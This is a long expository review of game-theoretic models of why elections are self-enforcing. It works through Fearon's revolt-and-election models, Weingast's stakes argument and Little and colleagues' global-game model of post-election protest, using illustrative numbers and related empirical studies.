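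If the other party has 100 supporters, 70 of them committed to the rules, and half of those 70 honestly believe that a doubtful act was lawful, then 35 people object and 65 stay quiet. An observer who correctly assumes that half of the committed approve will infer from the 35 objectors that 70 are committed. An observer who thinks that only one committed person in ten could honestly approve will put the number at 39. Doubtful acts therefore predictably reduce trust only if people underestimate how much others can sincerely disagree. Krishnarajan's results make that fairly plausible, because people who unconsciously bend their idea of democracy will find their own reading of an act obvious. Ingham proposes survey experiments to test the mechanism but doesn't report any.

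Forbearance can be the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about democracy. If a candidate illegally pressures an election official, bringing charges will convince many of the candidate's supporters that the government is persecuting its opponents, but holding back may encourage the next candidate to do the same. Ingham calls this the Democrat's Dilemma and offers no general solution. An aspiring autocrat's choice is simpler. He has good reason to seek out doubtful acts, since each one can divide the people who might later resist.

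### Weingast's likely reply

Weingast would probably explain the experimental results by saying that too much depends on who wins. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, argue that every successful constitution limits the stakes of power. Powerful groups that feel threatened by the party in office are likely to support action outside the constitution to protect themselves. On this view, partisans forgive their own side's violations largely because they fear the other side, and the remedy is to reduce that fear with rules that limit what a majority can do. In the example, if such rules cut the value of keeping A's party out from 5 to 1, B needs a *δ* above 0.4 instead of 2/3.

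Weingast could plausibly add that vague rules encourage the self-deception Krishnarajan found, which is a reason to write clearer ones. But the United States already has a Senate that overrepresents small states, a powerful Supreme Court and a constitution that is very hard to amend, and Graham and Svolik's respondents still forgave their own candidates. Rules that restrain majorities can also make it less obvious who has lost. When a candidate can win the presidency with fewer votes than the opponent, as happened in 2016, citizens can't tell from the vote total alone that the incumbent's party must leave office.

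Limiting the stakes also protects only those who could otherwise cause trouble. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. For decades afterwards, Congress tried to admit slave and free states in equal numbers, which gave southern senators enough votes to block action against slavery. This reassured slaveholders, who had the power to break up the union. The people they enslaved had no vote and no part in the bargain, under which neither party would defend them.

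## Fearon's case for elections over revolt alone

If citizens can make an incumbent hold elections by threatening to revolt, they could presumably use the same threat to demand lower taxes or better roads, and skip the elections. Fearon raised this puzzle in his 2006 draft as an objection to earlier theories of self-enforcing democracy. In Przeworski's account, losers comply because they expect another turn in office. But a coin toss could also allocate turns, and people could weight the coin to match each side's chances in a war, which they can't do with an election. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a concession by the rich, who avoid a revolution by letting the voter with the median income set the tax rate. But a dictator with that income would set the same rate. Both theories may explain why powerful people share office or money, but neither explains why they would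 use elections to do it.

Fearon's own explanation is that each citizen knows only a little about how the incumbent governs. He develops it in three models, which differ in how much citizens can see. The propositions and formulas below come from the 2006 draft, and the numbers are again invented. His 2011 article keeps the central argument and also considers incumbents whose faction controls the army and incumbents who cheat subtly.

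### When everyone can see what the incumbent does

Each year the incumbent in Model 1 receives resources worth *v*, gives some to each of *n* citizens and keeps the rest. The citizens see who got what, and each then decides whether to revolt. Revolting costs a citizen *c*, whether or not the revolt succeeds. If at least *k* citizens revolt, the incumbent falls and gets nothing from then on, and a similar person takes over. Everyone discounts next year's payoffs by a factor of *δ*, as in Weingast's game.

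In one equilibrium, nobody ever revolts and the incumbent keeps everything. In another, which is better for the citizens, they agree on a share *x* for each of them, and all of them revolt if the incumbent gives anyone less. If they ever fail to revolt when this happens, nobody revolts again and every later incumbent keeps everything. The citizens would then have lost what Fearon calls a collective reputation.

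The better equilibrium has to satisfy two conditions. First, the incumbent must prefer honesty. Let *X* be the total that goes to the citizens. An honest incumbent keeps *v* − *X* every year, which is worth (*v* − *X*)/(1 − *δ*) in all, while a thief gets *v* once and then loses office. Honesty pays if

*X* ≤ *δv*.

Second, each citizen must prefer paying *c* now to losing *x* in every future year, which means that

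*x* ≥ *c*(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

Suppose *v* is 1,000, there are 100 citizens and *δ* is 0.9. The citizens can get at most 900 a year between them, or 9 each. The incumbent keeps 100 a year, which is worth 1,000 today, as much as stealing everything once. For a citizen, 9 a year from next year onwards is worth 81 today, so each will revolt if revolting costs no more than 81.

The incumbent needs to keep 100 to have a reason to stay honest, and this amount rises if incumbents expect to lose office for other reasons. Fearon points out that *δ* can include the risk of a coup. If that risk lowers *δ* to 0.5, the incumbent needs to keep 500. The citizens then get 5 each and won't revolt if it costs more than 5.

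The benefits can go to only some citizens. If *k* is 40, 40 organised citizens can keep up the threat by themselves and take 22.5 each, while the other 60 get nothing. If *k* were 10, a group of 10 could take 90 each. Fearon likens this to many states in sub-Saharan Africa, where small groups could often seize power in a coup and leaders stole heavily from a divided rural majority.

Elections add nothing in this model because the incumbent can always take 1,000 and leave, which limits citizens to 900 however they organise. If incumbents governed in full public view, the threat of revolt would be enough without elections.

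### When each citizen sees only their own share

In Model 2, each citizen sees only what they themselves receive. Suppose each plans to revolt after any year in which they get less than 9. The incumbent can then rob 39 people, because a revolt by those 39 would be one person short of succeeding and the other 61 would not know that anything was wrong. The 39 can foresee this, so they don't revolt.

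Fearon shows that in the only peaceful equilibrium of this kind, the incumbent keeps everything and nobody protests. If a citizen were getting 9, the incumbent could take it without touching anyone else's share, and that citizen would have to revolt alone. The same is true of each of the 100 citizens.

The proof assumes that citizens react only to what they received that year. They could do better by also reacting to a lone protester. If they have two chances to protest each year, and all of them join the second protest whenever they see even one person at the first, they can each get 9 again. The victim needs a reason to protest first, since whoever does so loses *c*. In Fearon's equilibrium, the incumbent assumes that a victim who stays quiet will accept less, and gives them less in future. If *c* is 45, a quiet victim gets 4 a year from then on instead of 9, a loss just big enough to make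 protesting worthwhile.

This might work in a village, but in a country of millions some people protest about something every day, and the police can clear away a small protest before anyone hears of it. Fearon therefore assumes that outsiders notice a protest only if it has at least *m* participants, where *m* is more than one. Every peaceful equilibrium is then a dictatorship again, even if citizens use more complicated strategies, and the absence of protest is no evidence that people are content.

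One solution is to rely on a few large groups, such as trade unions or clans, that can learn what happened to their members and bring enough of them into the streets for the rest of the country to notice. But such groups can also run an oligarchy, so Fearon looks for a solution that works for a large, scattered population.

### Adding an election

Now the incumbent hands out the shares and then decides whether to hold an election. If there is one, the citizens vote for or against the incumbent and officials publish the totals. The incumbent leaves or stays, and the citizens decide whether to revolt. They all revolt if the incumbent cancels the election or loses it and stays.

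Citizens who got their 9 vote for the incumbent, and those who got less vote against. If the incumbent robs 39 people, the result is 61 to 39, and everyone learns of a theft that only the victims had noticed. Under the rule that Fearon uses first, the incumbent must leave office unless the vote is unanimous. Robbing even one citizen therefore removes the incumbent, and the citizens can get 9 each, as in Model 1, under the same conditions on *X* and *x*. Victims can reveal the theft by voting, without incurring *c*.

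Fearon shows that simple majority rule works as well on average as unanimity. With 101 citizens, a tie is impossible and the incumbent needs 51 votes. Each year the incumbent picks 51 people at random and gives them about 17.6 each. The other 50 get nothing and vote against the incumbent. The average citizen gets about 8.9, the same as if all 101 shared the 900 equally.

The winning threshold is therefore a convention, regardless of the threshold written in the constitution. If all citizens expected a revolt against anyone who stayed in office with less than 60 percent, an incumbent with 55 percent would have to leave office. The choice of convention still affects who receives benefits, because an incumbent who needs only 51 votes has no reason to give the other 50 people anything.

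The model is weakest on why people vote honestly. A new incumbent would give citizens the same payoff of 9 as an honest old one, so a citizen who has just been robbed gains nothing by voting the thief out. Fearon lets indifferent citizens vote according to how they were treated, which is legitimate in a proof. But a voter with even slight party loyalty is no longer indifferent, and may vote for a thief from the right party or against an honest incumbent from the wrong one. Vote totals would then be a weaker signal of how the incumbent had governed.

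### The calendar and the count

Citizens can use the date of an election to coordinate a revolt if the incumbent cancels the vote. Fearon separates this from the role of the vote count, from which citizens learn how many others have been treated badly.

*Autocratic Elections* offers some support for the first half of this argument. It attributes a link between elections and the downfall of dictators partly to the difficulty citizens have in signalling to each other when, and for how long, they are willing to mobilise. An election gives diverse opponents one mass event to organise around, even when the incumbent has no intention of losing.

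The vote count also helps citizens coordinate. If the incumbent loses but stays in office, everyone knows from the published result that it is time to revolt, even if the defeat was narrow.

In Fearon's equilibrium, all the citizens revolt against a loser who stays, including those who voted for that loser, so the vote total doesn't show how many people will resist. An incumbent who loses by 60 to 40 faces 100 rebels, because the 40 also want to preserve the agreement that protects their future shares. This theory is very different from the one that treats each vote as a potential fighter. It also relies on the incumbent's own voters more than seems plausible given the experiments on American partisans, though this matters less where *k* is low.

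### When bad luck looks like bad government

Even people who share what they know may not be able to tell whether the incumbent is to blame for their troubles, since a harvest can fail under an honest government. Model 3 isolates this difficulty by removing the coordination problem. It reduces the population to one citizen, or one group that acts together, who can remove the incumbent at a cost of *c*.

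The incumbent gives the citizen an amount *x*. With probability *α* the citizen ends up with *x*, and otherwise with nothing. A citizen who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the incumbent stole the money or the year was bad. If the citizen forgives bad years, the incumbent can steal everything and claim the year was bad. The citizen therefore has to revolt after every bad year, knowing that the incumbent was probably honest.

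Let *v* be 1,000, *δ* 0.9, *α* 0.8 and *c* 100. An honest incumbent now survives only four years in five, and so gives next year a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. By the same reasoning as in Model 1, the citizen can demand at most 720 a year. The money arrives four years in five, which makes 576 a year on average. In the fifth year the citizen pays 100 for a revolt, or 20 a year on average. Without elections, the citizen's average is

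*vα*²*δ* − *c*(1 − *α*) = 576 − 20 = 556.

Suppose the citizen can also announce "leave" or "stay" at the end of each year. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning a message that does not by itself change anyone's payoff. The citizen says "leave" after every bad year and revolts only if the incumbent ignores it. An incumbent who stays will be thrown out and get nothing, the same as by leaving, and so has no reason to stay. The citizen would carry out the threat, because after even one failure to revolt, every future incumbent would treat "leave" as an empty threat. The citizen therefore never has to revolt and averages the full 576.

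In a country of millions, people can't make an announcement like this without ballots and someone to count them. Fearon concludes that a mass public has to threaten revolt both if the incumbent ignores the election result and if the incumbent never holds an election.

An election recovers only 20 of the 164 that the citizen loses on average by not seeing what the incumbent did. If the citizen could see this, and only the weather was uncertain, the average would be 720. An election doesn't help the citizen tell a thief from an unlucky incumbent, and honest incumbents still lose office one year in five, but it reduces what the citizen loses from these mistaken dismissals.

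The saving grows as revolt becomes more dangerous. If *c* rises to 1,000, the citizen averages 376 without elections and 576 with them. Above about 1,850, revolt alone can't hold incumbents to account and the citizen gets nothing, but the threat behind an election remains believable until *c* reaches about 5,180. It remains believable for longer because more incumbents can see the citizen back down. Without an election, only the current incumbent knows that the year was bad and that the citizen let it pass, so the citizen risks less generous treatment only until the next incumbent takes over. An announcement is public, so a citizen who doesn't follow it up also loses credibility with every future incumbent. For people living under a brutal police force, the fact that elections can work even when revolt is very dangerous may be a better argument for holding them than the saving of 20.

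Fearon also considers incumbents who can't see whether the citizen has had a bad year, which is more realistic because people's welfare is partly subjective. The citizen can then let a bad year pass without anyone knowing. To be willing to revolt, the citizen must expect a new incumbent to be worth exactly 100 more than the old one. Without elections, each incumbent therefore has to give 820 in the first year and about 681 in later years. The citizen still averages 556. But if revolt costs 400, even giving away the entire 1,000 in the first year isn't enough to support the same average. The citizen then gets only 400 a year, against 576 with elections.

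In the 2006 draft, Fearon claims that 556 is the most a citizen can get without elections, but he marks that part of the proof "to be completed". The result seems plausible, because a citizen who ignored bad years would invite theft. Until the step is proved, the draft hasn't shown that the equilibrium with elections, which gives the citizen 576, is better than every possible system of revolt, though the equilibrium itself doesn't depend on that step.

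Better information should make citizens in this model more willing to defend elections. If *α* rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the citizen's average with elections rises from 576 to about 812, so citizens have more to lose. Consistent with this, *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* reports that more transparent democracies are less likely to collapse or have their leaders removed by irregular means. But transparent countries may be stable for other reasons, and the same rise in *α* reduces the revolt costs that elections avoid from 20 a year to 5.

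### Who would notice if one person stayed home?

The citizens in Model 1 will accept a loss of up to 81 to revolt because each believes that one absence would destroy the agreement. Fearon admits that this belief is implausible in a very large population, where nobody would notice one missing person. He relaxes the assumption a little by letting a particular group of at least *k* citizens be on call, so that the rest can stay home. But if 4 million people have to be on call, someone would need to keep a register of them, and the incumbent would have a strong reason to obtain it.

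Fearon prefers to think of the "citizens" as organisations that have already solved this problem internally. The reputation then belongs to a few dozen unions, churches or parties, which can see whether the others turned up. Alternatively, people may lose nothing by revolting once *k* have joined. The condition on *x* then disappears, though some people must still join before the total reaches *k*.

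Field experiments give some reason to worry about free riding. In *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming protest and how many others they expected to join. The day before the protest, they gave randomly chosen students truthful information about other people's plans. Students who learned that more people planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely to go. In game theory terms, the students' decisions were strategic substitutes, whereas a coordination problem requires the opposite pattern, strategic complements.

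The pattern isn't universal. Hager changed activists' beliefs about turnout before two right-wing rallies in Germany and their counter-rallies. Right-wing activists behaved like the Hong Kong students, but left-wing activists were more eager to go if they expected their own side to turn out.

Neither experiment involved a defeated incumbent who refused to leave. A march can be worthwhile with 50,000 people or with 60,000, so a student who hears that it will be large may reasonably decide that it doesn't need one more. A revolt achieves nothing if it falls short of *k*, so an extra person matters more near that point. But in Fearon's equilibrium everyone turns out and expects everyone else to do the same, so the crowd is far above *k*. The Hong Kong results suggest that people would stay home in that situation.

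### Forgiving a failure to revolt

The collective reputation has a second weakness, which would remain even if everyone could see who turned up. If the incumbent steals and too few people revolt, the agreement collapses, and in the equilibrium the citizens then accept getting nothing forever. But they would all later be better off if they forgot the failure and agreed to resist next time. If they expect to do this, the threat of permanent collapse is much weaker.

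Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2014), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, describe this "forgive and forget" problem in agreements among members of an elite who take turns in power. Their argument doesn't apply directly here, because it relies on everyone preferring to go back to the agreement, including the leader who broke it. An incumbent who faces passive citizens keeps 1,000 a year instead of 100 and doesn't want to go back. But the citizens can start resisting again without the incumbent's consent, as long as they convince each other.

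In Model 1, a citizen will accept a loss of up to 81 to revolt if the collapse would last forever. That limit falls to about 33 if people expect to restore the agreement after five years, and to about 8 if they expect to restore it after one. So a society whose people quickly forgive each other for staying home can support only revolts in which participants lose little. The model assumes that people never recover their confidence after a failed uprising. Real societies may find it hard to recover theirs, and in that case the threat is stronger than the figures for one and five years suggest.

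### The equilibrium in which nobody resists

Everyone staying passive is still an equilibrium in all three models, with or without elections. If nobody expects anyone else to revolt, an incumbent can hold an election on schedule, publish an honest count, lose by 90 to 10 and stay in office. In the better equilibrium, an incumbent who loses by 51 to 49 has to leave. Little and colleagues observe that models like this one enforce electoral rules by implicitly selecting one equilibrium over another.

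Bidner and colleagues raise the same objection to the 2011 article and add that the passive equilibrium is best for the incumbent. They argue that incumbents would still prefer a system without elections even if citizens always reached the equilibrium that was best for citizens. This is clearly true in Model 2, where the incumbent keeps ten times as much without an election. In Model 3 of the draft, incumbents should be indifferent, because they pay out 720 and have a one-in-five chance of losing office with or without elections.

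In 2011, Fearon identified a case where an incumbent may prefer fair elections. Without them, the government would serve the public reasonably well, but citizens would still revolt from time to time, and independent organisations could announce how much discontent there is. An incumbent's view of elections therefore depends on what citizens would do without them. An incumbent with passive citizens has no reason to start holding elections, so the theory explains how democracy lasts much better than how it begins.

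Fearon suggests that democracy may begin when citizens come to expect each other to resist, either through accidents or by watching people in other countries. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 countries that became democratic in those years, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He thinks it very unlikely that so many crossed some threshold of income or equality at the same time, and more likely that each successful uprising changed what people elsewhere expected of each other. He doesn't claim that his models explain this spread, and many dictators also lost their foreign backers when the Cold War ended.

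## Election results as a noisy measure of the ruler's popularity

In Fearon's models, citizens revolt if a defeated incumbent stays in office, because they would otherwise lose an agreement that protects them all. Little and colleagues' model has no such agreement, and the election result binds nobody. It only gives citizens information about how popular the incumbent is. They find that defeated incumbents may still leave quietly, but only if this information is reliable enough for citizens to predict what other citizens will do. Their January 2013 draft has a simpler model than the December version, which changes one of the draft's main conclusions.

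### From popularity to protest

Let *ω* be the incumbent's true popularity, which nobody observes directly. Each citizen's sentiment towards the incumbent, *θ*, equals *ω* plus or minus an amount specific to that person. *θ* is positive for people who like the incumbent and negative for people who don't. Citizens know only their own sentiment, but it gives them a hint about everyone else's, since someone who loathes the incumbent has some reason to think others do too. A coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private signal of the true state of affairs is called a global game.

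Officials then announce a result,

*e* = *ω* + fraud + noise,

where the noise covers everything else that separates the count from the public mood, such as which people bothered to vote. In the basic model everyone knows how much fraud there was. The incumbent sees the result and either yields or stands firm. If the incumbent stands firm, each citizen decides whether to protest.

The "citizens" here are only the people who might plausibly protest. Even the highest estimate that Little and colleagues cite for Russia's post-election protests of 2011–12 is 300,000 people, about 0.2 percent of the population.

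An incumbent who yields gets *y*, a number between 0 and 1. An incumbent who stands firm gets 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of potential protesters who turn out. If *y* is 0.6, the incumbent yields when expected protest exceeds 40 percent of potential protesters, because standing firm is then worth less than 0.6. An incumbent who expected to go to prison after yielding might have a *y* of 0.2 and would stand firm until expected protest passed 80 percent. In the example of the hundred citizens, 40 people could remove the incumbent whether or not the incumbent agreed, but here the incumbent decides how much protest to tolerate and would tolerate more if protest hurt less.

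If the incumbent stands firm, every citizen gets a payoff that depends on the incumbent's popularity and the size of the protest, because citizens want large protests against unpopular incumbents and small ones against popular incumbents. One person can't noticeably change the size of a large protest, so this part of the payoff doesn't affect anyone's decision. A citizen who joins also gets

−*c* − *d*(1 − *ρ*) − *bθ*.

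The fixed cost *c* covers things like lost wages and standing in the cold. The second term is danger, which shrinks as the crowd grows. The last term is the satisfaction of protesting against someone you dislike, and it is positive when *θ* is negative. Little and colleagues interpret *b* as polarisation, because a high *b* magnifies the differences between people who like the incumbent and people who don't. Citizens join if the three terms add up to more than zero, which means that

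*θ* < −[*c* + *d*(1 − *ρ*)] / *b*,

where *ρ* is now the turnout they expect. People who hate the incumbent enough will protest even if they expect to be nearly alone, and people who like the incumbent never will. Everyone in between wants to know what the others are going to do.

### What citizens learn from the count

An election result can change people's estimate of the incumbent's popularity, defined here as the share of the vote the incumbent would get on average in honest elections. Suppose everyone's best guess before the vote is 55 percent. Officials then announce 53 percent, but everyone knows they added 8 points, so citizens treat the result as 45 percent.

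They don't simply replace 55 with 45, because the count is noisy. They take an average, weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If the count is three times as precise as their earlier guess, their new estimate is

(1 × 55 + 3 × 45) / 4 = 47.5.

The incumbent has announced a victory, but citizens have concluded that fewer than half of voters support the incumbent. Their estimate would be the same if officials had added nothing and announced 45 percent, or added 20 points and announced 65 percent. Fraud therefore gains the incumbent nothing when citizens know its size. If the count were only a third as precise as citizens' earlier guess, they would rely mostly on that guess and estimate the incumbent's support at 52.5 percent.

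Each citizen then takes their own sentiment into account. Suppose this sentiment is as precise as the original guess. A citizen who feels the way people typically feel about an incumbent with 35 percent support will estimate popularity at 45 percent, and one who feels the way people typically feel about an incumbent with 60 percent support will estimate it at 50. Without the election, their estimates would have been 45 and 57.5. So a fairly reliable count narrows the gap from 12.5 points to 5, which makes it easier for each to guess what the other believes.

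### Two possible crowds after the same result

Now suppose the count is perfectly accurate, so everyone knows the incumbent's popularity. Potential protesters are probably more hostile than ordinary voters. Let their average sentiment be −25 when the incumbent's popularity is 50 percent, and rise by 1 with each extra percentage point of popularity. Individual sentiments follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 10. Let *c* = 5, *d* = 40 and *b* = 1.

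When the incumbent gets exactly 50 percent of the vote, expectations of either high or low protest turnout can prove correct. If everyone expects 97 percent of potential protesters to turn out, the cost of joining is 5 + 40 × 0.03 = 6.2, so the 97 percent with a sentiment below −6.2 join. If everyone expects 3 percent to turn out, the cost is 43.8, and only about 3 percent hate the incumbent enough to join. An incumbent with a *y* of 0.6 would leave in the first case and stay in the second. A third equilibrium, in which half of potential protesters turn out, is unstable because a slight change in expectations would move turnout towards one of the extremes.

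In this example, both the large and the small protest are possible when the incumbent's share is between about 46 and 54 percent. Below 46 percent only the large one is possible, and above 54 percent only the small one. Within this range, the legal threshold of 50 percent can serve as the focal point, so that an incumbent with 49 percent leaves on election night and one with 51 percent stays. Little and colleagues call this rule-based or democratic turnover. One of their examples is Georgia's 2012 parliamentary election, after which Mikheil Saakashvili admitted his party's defeat.

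The 50 percent rule can work in different circumstances. If *c* rises from 5 to 8, perhaps because employers start dismissing protesters, the range becomes roughly 43 to 51 percent, and citizens can still enforce the rule. If *c* rises to 10, the range becomes 41 to 49 percent, and an incumbent with 49.5 percent would face only a small protest, even if the constitution set the line at 50.

When the count is less accurate, the law can matter over a narrower range of vote shares. With weights of 1 and 3, as in the earlier calculation, and a prior guess of 50 percent, the range shrinks to about 49 to 51 percent. If people had expected 55 percent, the range would be about 47 to 49 percent, which doesn't include the legal threshold.

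### When the law no longer decides who leaves

If the count is noisy enough, only one level of protest is possible after any given result. In the example, this happens when the public information (the prior guess and the count together) is less than about 2.5 times as precise as one person's own sentiment. People then know too little about each other to sustain two different expectations, and they rely more on their own sentiment.

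When the count is only a third as precise as the public's prior guess, it gets a quarter of the weight in the public's new estimate of the incumbent's popularity. The incumbent leaves if that estimate is below about 51 percent. An incumbent whom people expected to get 55 percent can therefore lose the election and stay in office, as long as the count is above 38 percent. One whom people expected to get 45 percent has to leave even after a comfortable win if the count is below 68 percent. Little and colleagues call this semi-democratic turnover, because the outcome depends on the expected protest and not the legal threshold. Their examples include Slobodan Milošević and Eduard Shevardnadze, who initially claimed victory.

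Little and colleagues offer Algeria as the opposite case. In the first round of its 1991 parliamentary election, the Islamic Salvation Front got over double the vote of its nearest rival, and the army cancelled the second round. They suggest that the army might have accepted an even bigger Islamist victory. They may be right, but the army made the decision, and their model doesn't include an army. Algeria is therefore an example of a lost election that changed nothing, but it doesn't show that expected protest was the reason.

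Polarisation can have the same effect as a poor count. In the example, once *b* exceeds about 1.6, only one level of protest is possible even if the count is perfect, because people act mostly on their own feelings. When *b* is 2, an incumbent who wins less than 63 percent of the vote has to leave. If *c* then rises from 5 to 45, that threshold falls to 43 percent.

The January draft's formula contradicts its statement that a sufficiently informative election always makes several equilibria possible for some results. Even when everyone knows *ω* exactly, sentiments differ from person to person. If those differences matter enough, turnout grows only gradually as people expect more others to turn out, so there is only one equilibrium. In this version of the model, quiet compliance requires both a reliable count and a low enough *b*.

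### Fraud of unknown size

Citizens rarely know how many votes officials invented. In an extension of the model, they know only the average amount of fraud, but they also see a public report of how much took place this time. The report could come from foreign observers, journalists or people who posted videos from polling stations, and it also contains errors. Citizens correct the announced result in two ways, by subtracting the average fraud and by subtracting the reported fraud, and then average the two answers with their prior guess of the ruler's popularity.

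Suppose again that people expected 55 percent, that officials announce 53 and that they usually add 8 points. The report puts fraud at 14 points this time, which implies an honest result of 39. If the report is twice as precise as the count corrected for the usual fraud, it gets a weight of 6, and the new estimate is

(1 × 55 + 3 × 45 + 6 × 39) / 10 = 42.4,

compared with 47.5 without the report. More people protest as a result. They aren't angry about the cheating, since the model leaves anger out. They have learned that the incumbent is less popular than they thought and that others have learned it too. Little and colleagues cite Arturas Rozenas's finding that reports of fraud increase protest more when the official margin is small. Their model fits this, because after a landslide such a report changes few people's minds about whether to protest.

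An observers' report can matter even if it only confirms the usual 8 points. The estimate then hardly moves, from 47.5 to 46, but the total weight of public information rises from 4 to 10. This can bring back the second equilibrium and with it the chance to enforce a legal line. If people believe the observers, they may therefore help an honest incumbent's opponents accept defeat, as well as help citizens remove a cheat.

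Duley and Gai (2024), in *Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests*, conclude that doubts about the integrity of the vote weaken electoral rules in advanced democracies, where incumbents are more reluctant to leave office than the standard model implies. The doubts don't have to be justified. According to the University of Auckland's *Why do some politicians cling to power after electoral defeat?* (2023), mistrust of electoral institutions or fears of foreign meddling can be enough, and incumbents who want to keep office then deliberately reject the rules. An incumbent who expects to lose an honest election therefore has a reason to spread doubts beforehand.

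### Waiting to see how many people come

An incumbent doesn't have to decide on election night. In a second extension, the incumbent can also leave after seeing the protest, for a payoff of *y* − *γρ*, where *γ* (gamma) measures how much of the harm from protest remains after a late exit. Having waited, the incumbent leaves only if

*ρ* > (1 − *y*) / (1 − *γ*).

With *y* at 0.6 and *γ* at 0.2, this threshold is 50 percent. Before the protest it was 40 percent, so an incumbent who waits will leave only if the protest is larger. If 45 percent turn out, staying is worth 0.55 and leaving is worth 0.51, so the incumbent stays, even though leaving before the protest would have been worth 0.60. Little and colleagues call such incumbents "locked in", because they have already suffered some of the damage that an early exit would have avoided.

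Waiting can still make sense. Suppose the protest is equally likely to draw 10 percent or 70 percent of potential protesters. An incumbent who waits gets 0.90 in the first case and, by leaving late, 0.46 in the second. The average is 0.68, more than the 0.60 from leaving at once. But an incumbent who is sure 97 percent will come gets about 0.41 by waiting, and one who is sure only 3 percent will come has no reason to leave.

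The model links reliable counts to peaceful exits. If the count is reliable and citizens use the legal line, protest turnout will be close to everyone or close to no one, and the incumbent knows which. If the count is unreliable, the incumbent often expects a turnout somewhere in between and gambles on staying. Protesters then have to assemble before the incumbent leaves, as they did in Serbia and in Georgia in 2003. In the limit where the count reveals popularity perfectly, the only people who protest are those who would do so whatever others did. Little and colleagues see a resemblance to protests in settled democracies, where most participants don't expect to bring down the government.

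### What changed by December 2013

In the December version, the chance to leave late is part of the main model and known fraud disappears from it. Citizens also care whether the protest succeeds, meaning that it makes the incumbent leave, and no longer care directly about its size. The payoffs are:

| | Protest fails | Protest succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays home | 0 | −*b*₂*θ* |
| Protests | −*b*₁*θ* − *c* | −*b*₃*θ* − *c* |

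Little and colleagues assume that *b*₃ is greater than *b*₁ + *b*₂, so people who dislike the incumbent gain more from joining a protest if it succeeds. Suppose *c* = 10, *b*₁ = 0.25, *b*₂ = 0.5 and *b*₃ = 1.5. A citizen with a sentiment of −20 then gains 10 from joining a successful protest and loses 5 from joining a failed one. That citizen joins if the chance of success is above one in three. Citizens with a sentiment below −40 join whatever the chance of success, and those above −10 never join.

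This example uses the earlier bell curve and, like the waiting example, assumes that a protest needs half of potential protesters to succeed. Suppose everyone knows the incumbent's popularity. If it is below 35 percent, more than half of potential protesters are below −40, so the protest is bound to succeed. If it is above 65 percent, more than half are above −10, so the protest is bound to fail. Between 35 and 65 percent, the protest succeeds if the moderates expect it to and fails if they don't.

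In the December version, a precise enough count always makes several equilibria possible for some results, regardless of polarisation. This is because protest either succeeds or fails, so reliable information can move a citizen's estimate of the chance of success from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In the January version, people responded to the size of the crowd, which changes more smoothly. The January conclusion about polarisation therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary choice about what protesters care about. Strong feelings can still make the legal rule unenforceable in the December version. If all three *b*s double, the range of results with several equilibria moves from 35–65 percent to 55–70 percent. Citizens could then coordinate on a 60 percent rule but not on a 50 percent rule, and an incumbent who won 52 percent would have to leave office.

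Both versions also leave out an incumbent's supporters, except as people who stay home. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, add supporters who face their own coordination problem in deciding whether to back the regime or desert it. Bad news for the regime encourages opponents to rebel and supporters to desert, and each group responds more strongly because it expects the other to respond. A published result could therefore have a larger effect than it would if only protesters responded to it.

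### The disagreement with Fearon

In Fearon's account the winning threshold is a convention, and a 60 percent rule could work as well as a 50 percent one. Little and colleagues point out that in this kind of theory, if everyone fully knew everyone else's preferences, people could even obey an "election" that produced a random number, as long as each expected the others to obey it. But they argue that people who are uncertain enough about how others feel would ignore a random number, because it carries no information about who will protest. In their view, then, citizens cannot always enforce a rule by agreeing to it. The vote count also has to be informative, and the rule has to fall in the range where both large and small protests are possible.

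The later model partly avoids a weakness in Fearon's models, where an incumbent can lose by 90 to 10 and stay in office because nobody expects anyone else to protest. In the later model, the people who hate the incumbent most will protest anyway, and after a bad enough result there are so many of them that the moderates join too. The incumbent's own voters don't have to revolt to protect future benefits. However, the model covers a single election, so the incumbent has no next term to lose and no reputation to protect. It also takes the election as given, so it doesn't explain why an autocrat would hold one.

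Both accounts predict peaceful exits where people trust the count and trouble where fraud is ambiguous, so concessions in well-run democracies don't show which is right. Surveys of who protests when a loser stays in office would be better evidence. In Fearon's equilibrium, the protesters include many people who voted for the incumbent, but if Little and colleagues are right, almost all of them should dislike the incumbent. The accounts also differ on whether expectations matter. Where counts are poor, Little and colleagues' account implies that an incumbent who officially gets 55 percent should face more protest if polls had predicted 50 than if they had predicted 60, whereas in Fearon's account only the result matters. A cancelled election provides no new measure of popularity, so large protests after cancellations would support Fearon's account, unless people took the cancellation as a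 sign that the incumbent expected to lose.

Opinion polls seem to measure the same thing as *ω*. If an election mattered only for the information it provides, a reliable poll that put an incumbent at 25 percent should be about as dangerous as an election with that result. Yet many elected presidents have served out their terms with ratings that low. The most likely explanation is that citizens are willing to wait for the next scheduled vote, so the electoral calendar and rules matter apart from the information an election provides, much as Fearon says.

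Data on concessions don't settle the matter. *Presidential Election Concessions*, a dataset that Little built with the political scientist Anne Meng, covers presidential elections worldwide from 1980 to 2024. Losers concede more often in democracies than in autocracies, and fewer protests follow when they concede, as expected if losers leave quietly where rules work. But a concession might also calm people who would otherwise have protested, and Stanford FSI's *Throwin’ in the Towel* acknowledges that causation is hard to establish. The share of losers who clearly conceded passed 60 percent in 2020–2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Little adds that the rise has come mainly in unfair elections. This fits poorly with the theory that losers leave quietly when they can trust the count, though many of these losers were challengers with no office to give up.

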